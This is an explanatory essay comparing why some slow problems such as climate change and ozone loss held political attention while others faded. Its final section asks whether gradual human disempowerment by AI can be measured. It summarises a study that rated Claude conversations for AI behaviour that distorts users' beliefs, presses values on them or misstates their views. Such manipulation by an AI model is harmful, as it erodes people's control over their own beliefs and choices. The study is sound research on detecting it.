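These conferences get little general news coverage, so they have influence mainly through health ministries and campaign groups. Members also put off difficult subjects. At the 2024 conference in Panama, they could not agree on how to regulate newer products such as heated tobacco, and postponed the decision to the next one.

It is hard to show that the treaty has reduced smoking worldwide. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2019) compared cigarette consumption before and after governments adopted it in 2003 and found no significant change in the global trend. Consumption per adult fell faster than expected in rich countries and rose above the expected level in poorer ones. Many treaty members did pass stronger laws, but tobacco companies were expanding in poorer countries at the same time, and the study cannot show what would have happened there without a treaty.

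### What drove climate coverage in three countries

Mike Schäfer, Ana Ivanova and Andreas Schmidt compared climate conferences with other possible causes of news coverage in *What Drives Media Attention for Climate Change?*. They studied coverage from 1996 to 2010 in six newspapers: the *Sydney Morning Herald* and *The Australian*, the German *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Frankfurter Allgemeine*, and *The Hindu* and the *Times of India*. These published about 44,000 articles on climate change in that time.

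The researchers then looked for what moved climate change's monthly share of all articles up and down, using the three routes by which Kingdon thought officials learn of problems. Mahl and Guenther (2021), in *Issue attention*, list the measures:

- **Indicators:** local temperature, and an index of the deaths, damage and people affected by floods, storms, droughts, fires and heat waves at home and abroad.
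- **Focusing events:** the share of days in the month on which a UN climate conference was meeting, other summits such as the G8, the release of IPCC reports, and films such as *An Inconvenient Truth*.
- **Feedback:** parliamentary debates, scientific papers, and press releases from environmental groups and large polluting companies.

The researchers used time series regression to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. UN climate conferences and the activities of international groups such as Greenpeace strongly increased coverage in Australia, Germany and India. According to the European Journalism Observatory's summary of the research, *Climate Change Coverage* (2013), neither temperature nor extreme weather had a systematic effect in Australia or India. Floods did have an effect in Germany, probably because of one disaster in 2002. IPCC reports raised coverage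 only in Germany, and scientific papers had no effect in any of the countries. Domestic politics mattered in Australia and Germany.

This is the best support for the view that a schedule brings attention, and it fits poorly with the view that weather does. But environmental groups issue many of their press releases because a conference is coming, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The period also includes the 2009 Copenhagen summit, which drew far more reporters than an ordinary conference. And the study measured how much newspapers printed, which may be a poor guide to how hard ministries were working.

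The same research group compared newspapers in 27 countries and found clearly more climate coverage where the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, required governments to limit emissions. Those countries were also richer, and their newspapers could presumably afford more environmental reporters.

### Attention between conferences

Coverage can rise during a conference without staying higher afterwards. In *The Event-Centered Nature of Global Public Spheres*, Wozniak, Wessler and colleagues (2021) followed eight newspapers in Germany, India, South Africa and the United States from July 2012 to December 2019. They used software to sort the results of a keyword search and kept 19,593 articles that dealt with climate change in substance. They tested whether coverage rose only in the weeks of a conference and whether the 2015 Paris summit had raised it permanently. Coverage quickly returned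 to its earlier pattern after each conference, including Paris. The school strikes had a similarly brief effect.

The yearly climate conference still produces a peak in news coverage, but it has not stopped the general decline. In the month of the Belém conference, the Media and Climate Change Observatory (2025) found 23% more climate coverage in the world's newspapers than in October, and 48% more in Latin America. Worldwide coverage was still 24% lower than in November 2024, when there had also been a conference. The observatory's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025) put the whole year's coverage 38% below the 2021 peak. In February 2026, coverage was 31% lower than a year earlier (Media and Climate Change Observatory, 2026).

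Conferences can also delay decisions. Dinakar (2025), in *Kicking climate can down the road amid fears of another weak summit*, reported that proposals on phasing out fossil fuels and on climate finance had dropped out of the Belém text and would have to wait for the conference in Turkey. That conference, in Antalya, did not settle the fossil fuel question either. Under the convention's draft rules, an item that members do not finish goes automatically onto the next agenda, so three disputed subjects from Antalya will go to Addis Ababa in November 2027. The rule stops anyone from quietly dropping a subject, but it also lets a government block one every year without having to defeat it.

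Attendance fell after the Dubai conference of 2023, but Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reports 124,611 registered participants in Antalya, the most at any climate conference. Many people now attend for the trade fair, side events and business deals, so high attendance is weak evidence that governments are paying more attention to the negotiations.

### The American withdrawals

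A treaty conference can require only its members to prepare for it. President Trump first took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined within months. Trump gave notice again when he returned to office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. His first exit took longer because the agreement barred members from giving notice during its first three years. The second took only the standard one-year notice period.

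WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026) reports that then, on 7 January, he ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations and treaties, including the 1992 climate convention and the IPCC. The White House called such institutions "irrelevant to or in conflict with our interests", according to the energy news service Argus. The United Nations' formal notice, *United States of America* (2026), gives 27 February 2027 as the date the country leaves the convention. No other country has announced that it would leave.

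The government had stopped preparing before the withdrawals took effect. In April 2025 it missed the deadline for its yearly report on greenhouse gas emissions for the first time, although the convention still required the report. It sent no delegation to Belém or Antalya. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press, found that the main American television networks gave Belém relatively little coverage, though the lack of a delegation may not have been the reason.

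The conferences carried on without the United States. In Antalya the Brazilian diplomat André Corrêa do Lago, who had presided over the Belém conference, said no other country had left the Paris Agreement or asked to leave the convention (Folha de Pernambuco's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago*). Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance* describes a coalition of American governors, mayors and members of Congress that brought about 120 people, more than many official delegations. The coalition could not negotiate for the United States, though its members could promise that the country would return.

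Returning may be harder this time. A country has to belong to the convention before it can join the Paris Agreement (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026), so after February a future president would have to rejoin both. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, but lawyers disagree about whether a president could rely on that vote or would need a new one.

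Trump's list did not include the ozone treaty. Leaving it would hurt American companies because its members may not trade the main controlled chemicals with non-members. The climate treaties have no comparable penalty.

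## The view that costs and interests decide, tested on problems that lost attention

The ozone treaty penalises any country that leaves it, and its members could accept that penalty because the controls cost them little. Sceptics think low cost explains the rest of the treaty's success too. They argue that a slow problem stays on the agenda when the remedy is cheap and few people oppose it, because governments then expect results and so pay for the monitoring and attend the meetings. In their view, the curve, panel or conference that seems to carry a problem is a symptom of its being tractable, and would do little for a problem that is expensive to solve.

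### Montreal and Kyoto

Ozone depletion is the best case for the view that costs and interests decide. A few chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs, and the largest of them, DuPont, got only about 2% of its sales from them. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that international controls offered DuPont and a few other producers a more profitable market in replacement chemicals just as CFCs were becoming less profitable. They also credit the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes how the chemical industry first opposed a binding treaty and later helped make it work.

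The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, compares the ozone treaty with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change. He thinks US decisions largely determined how both turned out, and that those decisions followed from what officials expected Americans to gain and lose. The table gives the estimates he uses, in billions of dollars. The Montreal figures are EPA estimates from the time, in 1985 prices. Sunstein compiled the Kyoto figures, in 1990 prices, from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

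| | Montreal Protocol | United States alone meets its Montreal limits | Kyoto Protocol | United States alone meets its Kyoto limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to Americans | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs to Americans | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

On these figures, a dollar spent under the ozone treaty would bring Americans about $170 in benefits, and a dollar spent under Kyoto about four cents. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if it had acted alone. Most of the benefit came from saving lives. The EPA projected that without controls more than five million Americans would die by 2165 of skin cancer caused by ozone loss, and that halving CFC use would cut the number to about 200,000. Officials in the Reagan administration disagreed over how hard to push for controls until the president's Council of Economic Advisers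 found that the value of the lives saved far exceeded even the industry's estimate of the costs.

The Senate's votes were consistent with the figures. In 1987 it voted 80 to 2 to ask President Reagan for strong controls on CFCs. Ten years later it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries. Sunstein thinks other governments also followed their interests at Kyoto. Germany and Britain accepted cuts of 8%, but Germany's emissions were already 10% below their 1990 level, after East German industry collapsed, and Britain's were 5% below. Russia promised only to return to its 1990 level, when its emissions were already 30% below it.

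The two sets of estimates are less comparable than they look. Economists reduce the value of future benefits by a yearly percentage, the discount rate. A benefit of $1,000 in a hundred years counts as about $138 today at a rate of 2%, but as less than $8 at 5%. The EPA used a fairly low rate for ozone, and Sunstein acknowledges that a lower rate would greatly increase the estimated benefits of cutting greenhouse gases. Estimates of Kyoto's cost to the United States ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. Kyoto's benefit was also tiny partly because the treaty required small cuts from rich countries and none from poor ones, and would have reduced warming by only about 0.03 °C by 2100. Sunstein believes a better-designed agreement would be worth its cost. His argument depends only on officials at the time having believed something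 like these numbers, and the Senate votes suggest that they did. But he compares just two treaties, as he acknowledges.

### How attention lowered the cost

Sunstein's history of CFCs suggests that public attention changed the cost of the remedy, which sceptics tend to treat as a fixed fact about the problem. In the mid-1970s American consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and the ban on CFCs in most spray cans followed in 1978. By 1987 American producers therefore had less to lose from a treaty and had already had a reason to look for substitutes. Most Europeans took little interest in those years, and their governments, Britain's above all, resisted controls on CFCs for another decade, partly to protect the manufacturer ICI. Substitutes were no more expensive to invent in Europe, so cost alone can't explain the difference.

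DuPont had largely stopped its search for substitutes after 1980, when the threat of new regulation receded, and took it up again in 1986. The replacements were not yet on the market when governments signed the treaty in 1987. DuPont introduced its first blends of HFCs in 1991, according to *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants* in the trade magazine ACHR News. The World Resources Institute's *Ozone Protection in the United States* found that many American industries then gave up CFCs faster or at lower cost than expected. So part of what made the phase-out cheap came after governments had committed to it. The sceptics still have a point, because chemists in 1987 had good reason to think they could replace a family of refrigerants, and nobody could have said the same about coal and oil.

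### Tobacco and climate change

Tobacco control faced far richer and more determined opponents than ozone protection did. CFC makers could sell a replacement, but cigarette companies had none, and they fought for half a century to keep their customers. Smoking still stayed on one agenda or another throughout. A sceptic can answer that the remedies cost governments very little, since a cigarette tax raises money and a smoking ban needs almost no budget. The opposition also shrank as the share of adults who smoke fell, but that share fell partly because of the taxes, bans and lawsuits that campaigners had won, so the campaign weakened its own opponents. Campaigns do not routinely achieve this, as the much milder treatment of alcohol shows.

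Climate change is the strongest evidence against the sceptics, because its remedies were expensive and it kept returning to the news anyway. The Senate rejected the terms of Kyoto before delegates had agreed on them, and President George W. Bush abandoned the treaty in 2001, yet coverage peaked in 2007, 2009, 2019 and 2021. In 2007, Sunstein noted that Americans ranked the environment twelfth among the country's problems, and suggested that changing their attitudes might take a vivid disaster, a climate equivalent of September 11. Coverage reached its first great peak that same year. Attention has lowered some costs as well. Germany began guaranteeing high prices for solar power in 2000, other governments followed, and the price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s.

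A high cost may prolong attention, because opponents of an expensive remedy keep fighting it and the press covers the fight, whereas governments could settle ozone and acid rain and move on. Cost seems to explain a good deal about whether governments solve a problem, as the sceptical view holds, but it explains much less about whether people keep talking about the problem. Among the four main cases, the hardest problem to solve has had the most coverage.

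### The trouble with studying successes

All four of those problems reached the agenda, so they are a poor test of any explanation. Suppose there are twenty slow problems, ten of which have a regular treaty meeting. Four of the twenty hold attention, and all four have a meeting. Someone who studied only those four might conclude that meetings hold attention. Studying all twenty would show that six others have meetings but lose attention. A meeting may still be necessary, but only 40% of the problems with one hold attention.

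The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed in 1990 how large this error can be. Scholars had looked at Taiwan, South Korea and a few other fast-growing economies and concluded that holding down trade unions helps poor countries grow. When she added the other developing countries, most of the relationship disappeared.

Biodiversity loss, antimicrobial resistance and land degradation are a better test. Each does serious harm over decades, and governments have set up many official bodies and processes to deal with them.

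### Biodiversity loss

Governments signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1992, at the same Rio summit as the climate convention, and its members meet about every two years. They promised to slow the loss of species and habitats by 2010 and failed. They then set 20 targets for 2020 and fully met none. In 2022 they adopted 23 more for 2030, including the protection of 30% of the world's land and sea. According to Down To Earth's *CBD COP17* (2026), a UN report published before the October 2026 conference in Yerevan, Armenia, found that the world was on course to meet only one of the 23, the target on limiting the harm climate change does to nature. Almost nine in ten members had set national targets, but fewer than half of the targets they had assessed were on track.

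The subject also has a science panel, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments founded in 2012. In its 2019 assessment, the panel estimated that about a million species face extinction, many within decades. Conservation groups are among the oldest and richest advocacy organisations in the world.

*Our House Is Burning* (Legagneux, Casajus and colleagues, 2018) compared news coverage of biodiversity and climate change in twelve newspapers from the United States, Canada and Britain between 1991 and 2016. It searched for climate terms such as "global warming" and biodiversity terms such as "endangered species", and excluded articles that both searches returned. Until 2000, the two subjects got about the same coverage. Over the whole period, climate change got 3.3 times as much, and in 2016 up to eight times as much.

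The amount of research doesn't explain the gap in newspaper coverage between climate change and biodiversity. Climate publications began to outgrow biodiversity publications only in 2006, several years after the coverage had diverged. Legagneux and colleagues also listed major events in advance and compared them with the peaks in coverage. Events matched 14 of the 17 climate peaks but only 5 of the 15 biodiversity peaks. Biodiversity conferences, in particular, hardly registered in the coverage.

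The keyword search probably missed some stories, since a reporter can write about dying bees without using the word "biodiversity". It did not register an IPBES report on pollinators that got a lot of press. IPBES also existed for only the last few years of the study, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a mature panel could do. Even so, the final gap is large, although the two subjects started with similar coverage and both had treaties from the same summit.

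Of the explanations that Legagneux and colleagues consider, the lack of a benchmark seems the most useful. Climate negotiators can argue about 1.5 °C or 2 °C, but biodiversity has no equivalent number. The best-known candidate, the Living Planet Index from the conservation group WWF, is easy to misread because it averages proportional changes across thousands of animal populations, using a geometric mean. If one population falls from 50 animals to 5 and another stays at 1,000, the geometric mean of the ratios 0.1 and 1 is 0.32, an average decline of 68%. The total number of animals has fallen by only 4%. Reporters have often taken the published figure, 73% in the 2024 edition, to mean that nearly three-quarters of wild animals have disappeared.

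The biodiversity case also fits the view that costs decide. Governments have promised to raise $200 billion a year for biodiversity by 2030 and remain far short of it. Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity* (2026) cites estimates that the world needs to spend $700 billion a year more than it does now, and that about $2.4 trillion a year goes to subsidies that can harm nature. Farmers, fishing fleets and energy companies receive much of that money. The subsidies were among the most contested subjects in Yerevan, according to Geo News' *Nations commit to get nature goals back on track* (2026), which also describes a rare fight over whether to approve scientific reports. Campaigns for single species have done better. Governments agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982 and a ban on the international ivory trade in 1989.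 Few countries still had a whaling industry by 1982, so low costs could explain the moratorium, but so could the whales' appeal as symbols.

Cost can't explain the timing. Climate change began to get more attention than nature protection after 2000, although protecting nature was not obviously more expensive than replacing fossil fuels.

### Antimicrobial resistance

Bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs that once killed them, and every use of an antibiotic gives the survivors an advantage. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of this in 1945. The first thorough worldwide estimate, published in 2022, found that 1.27 million deaths in 2019 would not have happened if the same infections had responded to drugs, and that 4.95 million would not have happened without the infections at all. Researchers had to model most of the figures, because many hospitals in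 poorer countries cannot test for resistance. Campaigners such as Carelli and Cars (2025), in *Give evidence real power*, usually cite the smaller figure, as over a million deaths a year.

If costs and interests decide, antibiotic resistance should be an easy problem. The World Bank estimated in 2017 that poorer countries could contain it for about $9 billion a year, through better laboratories, cleaner hospitals and less use of antibiotics on farms, and that the returns would be many times larger. Some livestock farmers object, but nobody loses as much as oil companies do from climate policy. New drugs are the expensive part. Doctors ought to keep a new antibiotic in reserve, so its maker sells very little of it, and governments have to pay companies in some other way.

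Governments have discussed antimicrobial resistance at the highest level twice, at UN meetings in 2016 and 2024. *Shaping the future of AMR evidence-based action*, by ReAct, a network that campaigns on antibiotic resistance, lists the bodies they have created, including a group of global leaders in 2020 and a partnership platform in 2023. The evidence panel took longer. An expert group recommended one in 2019, according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR, which coordinates the four international agencies responsible. In September 2024 the UN asked for the panel to be set up by 2025. The agencies published the first full draft of its founding document on 11 November 2025.

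According to Global Strategy Lab (2025), that draft leaves decisions to thirty independent experts and gives government representatives a smaller part than an earlier version did. Governments would therefore have less power to delay or soften a report than they have at the IPCC, but they may also feel less bound by its findings. The Center for Global Development's *Proposals for improving the Draft 1 of the Founding document* (2025), a joint statement by organisations that followed the process, welcomes the move towards an expert-led panel but calls the structure insufficient. *What the Independent Panel for Evidence for Action Against AMR Can Learn* reviews earlier health panels, six of them in depth, and concludes that success may depend less on such design questions than on how the panel positions itself.

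One form of antibiotic resistance did win political attention in Britain. In 2001 the health department made English hospitals report bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium resistant to several common antibiotics. Newspapers ran stories about dirty wards, and the Conservatives made hospital cleanliness a theme of the 2005 election. The Labour government had already promised to halve the infections by 2008, and it did. People could picture a dirty ward, ministers could set a target for the number of infections, and each hospital was plainly responsible for its own figure. Attention then faded. Resistance in general can't be tied to one place or culprit, and the deaths it causes are usually recorded as pneumonia, sepsis or the result of a failed operation.

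### Land degradation

Land degrades when soil erodes, salt builds up in irrigated fields, or herds strip pasture faster than it grows back. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report 17–28 August 2026* says land degradation affects up to 40% of the world's land, and that more than three billion people live in areas that have experienced it. The UN Convention to Combat Desertification dates from 1994 and is nearly as old as the climate convention. Its members also meet about every two years.

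Land degradation is poorly measured. Satellite images from the 1980s showed the edge of the Sahara moving back and forth with the rain, rather than advancing steadily southwards as many people had pictured in the 1970s. The current official indicator combines land cover, plant growth and the carbon stored in soil, and counts land as degraded if any of the three has worsened. The rule is defensible but hard to explain in a headline. About 40% of countries do not report figures, according to Down To Earth's *UNCCD COP17 opens in Ulaanbaatar with a single demand* (2026). Estimates of the degraded area range from 1.5 to 2 billion hectares, while restoration pledges cover about 1 billion.

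Land degradation has had dramatic events, but people came to associate them with other problems. A drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, killed many thousands of people in the early 1970s and led to a UN conference on desertification in Nairobi in 1977. The Ethiopian famine of 1984 reached far more television viewers, who sent money for food. Few of them thought about the condition of the soil, and reporters left when the famine ended.

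The August 2026 conference in Mongolia shows how little regular meetings can achieve. Governments had failed to agree on drought rules in 2024. Agência Brasil's *Afetada por disputas geopolíticas, COP17 termina com poucos avanços* (2026) reports that African countries wanted binding commitments, the Europeans wanted voluntary ones, and the United States wanted to stop discussing the subject. American delegates also blocked several agenda items on the first day, including one on the role of civil society. Members postponed the drought rules again, but they made drought a permanent agenda item, so nobody can block its discussion in future. Scheduled meetings seem best at producing this kind of result.

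Down To Earth's *Combat desertification COP17* (2026) reports that a dollar spent restoring degraded rangeland typically returns four to six dollars, yet only 24 countries mention rangelands in their climate plans, compared with 181 that mention forests. High returns are evidently not enough, partly because the benefits go mostly to poor farmers and herders, who have little influence over the governments and investors with the money. Sunstein notes that skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatened light-skinned people, and the rich countries where many of them lived also made most of the CFCs, so the people with the most to lose could act on the cause. His view works better as an account of whose costs and benefits count than of costs and benefits in general.

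### The seven cases compared

The ratings in the table are judgements, and some could reasonably be a grade higher or lower. The evidence of low attention is strongest for biodiversity, where it includes a count of articles, and mostly indirect for resistance and land degradation.

| Problem | Indicator | Assessment body | Symbolic event | Organisations | Scheduled meetings | Cost of remedies | Attention |
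|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Strong | Strong | Moderate: 1964 report | Strong | Moderate: every two years since 2006 | Low for governments, high for a rich industry | Lasted, often at local level |
| Acid rain | Strong | Strong in Europe, late in the United States | Strong: dying forests | Moderate | Strong in Europe | Moderate, and lower than forecast | Lasted until the main laws passed |
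| Ozone depletion | Strong | Strong | Strong: ozone hole | Moderate | Strong: yearly | Low | Lasted until governments tightened the treaty |
| Climate change | Strong | Strong | Strong but brief | Strong | Strong: yearly | High | Repeated peaks |
| Biodiversity loss | Weak: no agreed number | Moderate: since 2012 | Weak: single species only | Strong | Moderate: every two years | High | Far behind climate change since 2000 |
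| Antimicrobial resistance | Weak: occasional estimates | Weak: panel slow to form | Weak: hospital infections in a few countries | Weak | Weak: two UN meetings | Low, apart from new drugs | Brief, mostly among specialists |
| Land degradation | Weak: many countries don't report | Weak: occasional reports | Weak: famines, remembered as famines | Weak | Moderate: every two years | Moderate, and below the benefits | Little outside the affected countries |

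The table rules out several simple explanations. Treaty meetings are not enough to hold attention, because biodiversity and land degradation have had them for about thirty years. Well-funded organisations are not enough either, because biodiversity has many of them. A cheap remedy is also not enough, or resistance would have done much better, and it isn't necessary, because climate change has held attention without one.

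Having a strong indicator best matches which problems held attention. All four that did had one, and the other three did not. The Keeling Curve ran for thirty years before climate change reached the agenda, so an indicator is not enough by itself, though it may be necessary. Indicators may also be a result of attention, since governments that cared more about their soil would presumably measure it and report the figures.

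The strength of a problem's indicators is also hard to separate from the nature of its cause. Cigarettes, sulphur, CFCs and carbon dioxide are each a single thing that somebody makes or burns. A single cause is easier to measure, and it is also easier to picture, blame on a company and limit in a treaty. Species disappear because of farming, fishing, hunting, pollution and invasive animals, and resistance and land degradation have nearly as many causes. If having one main cause is what holds attention, strong indicators would appear in the same four rows even if they had no effect on attention.

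Seven cases are too few to settle this. Even if each of the five carriers and the cost of remedies could only be high or low, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the table covers at most seven. The most useful case to add would be a slow problem with many causes and one trusted number.

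## Can gradual disempowerment by AI be measured?

Gradual disempowerment has even more possible causes than biodiversity loss, and it has no trusted number. Kulveit and colleagues propose about a dozen measures, but they warn that many of the systems they want to measure have no outside reference point. A doctor can compare a patient's temperature with 37 °C, but nobody knows what a normal level of human influence over the economy would be.

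### What researchers could count

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues start with labour's share of national income and suggest adding an AI share, separate from both labour and capital. They would also measure how many major company decisions AI systems mostly make, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and how wealth divides between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people.

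A hypothetical example shows why an AI share would be hard to calculate. An insurer pays £6 million in wages and keeps £4 million in profit, so labour's share is 60%. It then replaces staff who cost £3 million with an AI service that costs £1 million. The insurer now pays £3 million in wages and keeps £6 million in profit. If the AI company spends £0.2 million of its fee on wages, labour's share of the same £10 million falls to 32%. The AI share is 10% if statisticians count the fee, but 30% if they value the work at what the staff used to cost. National accounts would record most of the change as higher profit.

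For culture, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring what share of widely consumed content is created mainly by people, how common and how deep relationships with AI systems are, and how the spread of ideas changes. They also want tests of how well AI systems can move people emotionally, write persuasive prose or invent ideologies, because most existing tests cover science and mathematics. Their political measures are the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and the security forces; and how far elections and other democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. Some of these would give false alarms, since tax codes, for instance, were growing longer and harder to read decades before anyone drafted them with AI.

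Losing influence in one area can cause losses in another, so the proposal also covers the ways one kind of power turns into another, such as lobbying and financial regulation. But it doesn't explain how to collect any of these figures or how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. Until someone can make that distinction, it will often be unclear whether a rising figure is good or bad.

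### Attempts at an index

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal definition for one person who takes advice from an AI system. In simplified notation, the index at time *t* is

*D*(*t*) = *V*(alone) − E[*V*(*t*)].

Here *V*(alone) is the value of what the person could have achieved without an adviser, and E[*V*(*t*)] is the expected value of where they are heading with one. Both are measured by the goals the person had at the start. If someone could have reached an outcome worth 10 alone and now expects one worth 7, the index is 3. If the adviser helps, the index is negative. Under the paper's assumptions, the outcome people can secure without relying on the adviser gets worse as the adviser's influence grows. The model leaves out advisers that change people's goals, which is much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear in the cultural sphere. Using the index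 would also require knowing what a person would have done without AI, which becomes harder to find out as fewer people work without it.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes observable signs that public institutions are losing the capacity to act. Its model assumes that this capacity erodes by 8% a year, a figure drawn from research on organisations that outsourced work and on people who relied on AI. At that rate, half would be gone in just over eight years. The paper also tries rates from 3% to 15%, which would put the halfway point between about four and 23 years. Outsourcing and individual skill loss are rough proxies for what happens when a ministry hands its work to AI, so a wide range is appropriate, but this one is too wide to guide policy.

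### What the assessments concede

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives several reasons why the evidence is thin. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI. Outsiders have little access to real conversations, and many uses of chatbots are too new for long-term studies. The reviewers accept that effects on individuals could accumulate across the economy and politics until they cross some threshold. But they call these possibilities "highly speculative" and say that researchers lack methods to detect or measure effects on that scale.

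The UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists in 2025, and the panel published its first findings in July in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It found that existing evidence provides snapshots, such as engagement figures and case studies, "but not the cumulative trajectory". The two assessments are not independent, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and its report cites the earlier one.

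*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the effects of advanced AI on society "diffuse and difficult to study". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that even in military AI, gradual disempowerment lacks a clear formal definition, and that people might hand over authority before anyone detects the decline in human control.

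Ozone loss was only a prediction in 1974 and turned out to be real, but chemists could already say which instrument would show whether it was happening. Nobody can yet say how to measure whether people are losing influence to AI.

### Series that already exist

Without an indicator designed to measure gradual disempowerment, people can only use figures that somebody already publishes. The U.S. Census Bureau has asked American firms about AI since 2023. From December 2025 to early May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms said they used it, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The trade publication TechInformed, citing a government working paper, gives just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

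Anthropic has published two figures on how much of its own work its Claude models do. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its engineers merged into the company's software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work.

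*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring disempowerment itself. The study, led by researchers at Anthropic, rated 1.5 million conversations between Claude and its users.

| Series | Keeper | Start | Latest value | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI | US Census Bureau | 2023, with a new question from November 2025 | Just over 21%, second quarter of 2026 | How much work firms hand over, and whether they could take it back |
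| AI research and development that AI leads | Anthropic | Figures from February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Other laboratories; the ratings come from Anthropic's own models |
| Merged code that AI writes | Anthropic | Figures from early 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Who decides what the code should do |
| Labour's share of US business output | US Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1947 | About 54%, late 2025 | Culture and politics; whether AI caused a change |
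| Disempowering patterns in conversations | Anthropic | Late 2024, for conversations with user feedback | 0.076% with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, December 2025 | Other chatbots; what people do after the conversation |

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues regard people as disempowered in a given situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might tell them that the forest is only scrubland, press them to put jobs before trees, or draft a public comment that misstates their view.

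A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the researchers rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings in a test set fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard, because it counts "mild" as agreeing with "moderate", and several of the study's main results depend on the difference between them.

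In the week of 12–19 December 2025, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. About one in 2,100 showed signs that such a distortion had happened, such as the user acting on a false belief. The researchers think this is an underestimate, because people who come to regret following advice may never return to say so. Moderate or severe potential to disempower the user in any of the three ways appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of the total.

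This difference makes any trend hard to interpret. If five in every hundred conversations moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.35 percentage points, even if the rate within each subject stayed the same. Sharma and colleagues did find a rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, but only in conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback. They say a change in who gives feedback might explain the rise, and that they can't attribute it to any particular model.

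The study examines conversations one at a time, so it can't detect someone losing a job or a say in local politics. The researchers suggest a link between these conversations and gradual disempowerment. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone before AI systems do so by themselves. If those teams produce work that doesn't reflect the values of the people in them, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

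### The Census survey against the six conditions

The Census survey is the most independent of the new series, so it is a fair one to judge by the six conditions for a working indicator. The condition it meets best is having a trusted keeper. The Census Bureau has no obvious stake in how many firms use AI, and it surveys a nationally representative sample every two weeks.

The series is short, however, and it already has a break. The bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it began asking about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). About 9% of firms used AI in mid-2025 under the old wording. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a figure of about 18% at the end of the year under the new wording. The old figure had grown by 68% in the year to September, so some of the increase is probably real, but it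 isn't possible to tell how much from these numbers. The gaps in the American blood lead surveys did less harm, because the method stayed comparable.

"One firm in five uses AI" is easy to remember, but other measures give different figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Allen also cites a survey in which about 41% of respondents used generative AI for work. All three figures can be correct, so a campaigner and a software company could each choose the one that suits them.

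The survey doesn't link AI adoption to harm. It counts a bakery that asks a chatbot to write its menu the same as a lender that lets an AI system refuse loans. Nobody has connected a given level of adoption with a loss of human influence the way Doll and Hill connected cigarettes with lung cancer, and most economics ministers would welcome a rise in adoption. The survey does show which sizes and types of firm are adopting AI, which would help to identify a cause, but there is no reason to hold those firms responsible until a harm is established.

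Firms gain little by misleading the Census Bureau, so deliberate manipulation is unlikely. But as software companies add AI to programs that offices already use, more firms may answer yes without having decided to adopt it. Once nearly every firm uses AI, the figure will level off near 100%, even if those firms hand over more work to it. The survey therefore meets one condition well, fails on length and the link to harm, and partly meets the other three.

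Labour's share of income is a better indicator in several respects. It has nearly eighty years of data from a trusted source, and people who live on wages have an obvious interest in it. But in the United States it fell by several points in the 2000s, long before firms had chatbots, and economists still disagree over how much to blame imports, weaker unions or more powerful companies. If it fell again, they would have the same argument, with AI as another possible cause.

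### Who would keep the figures

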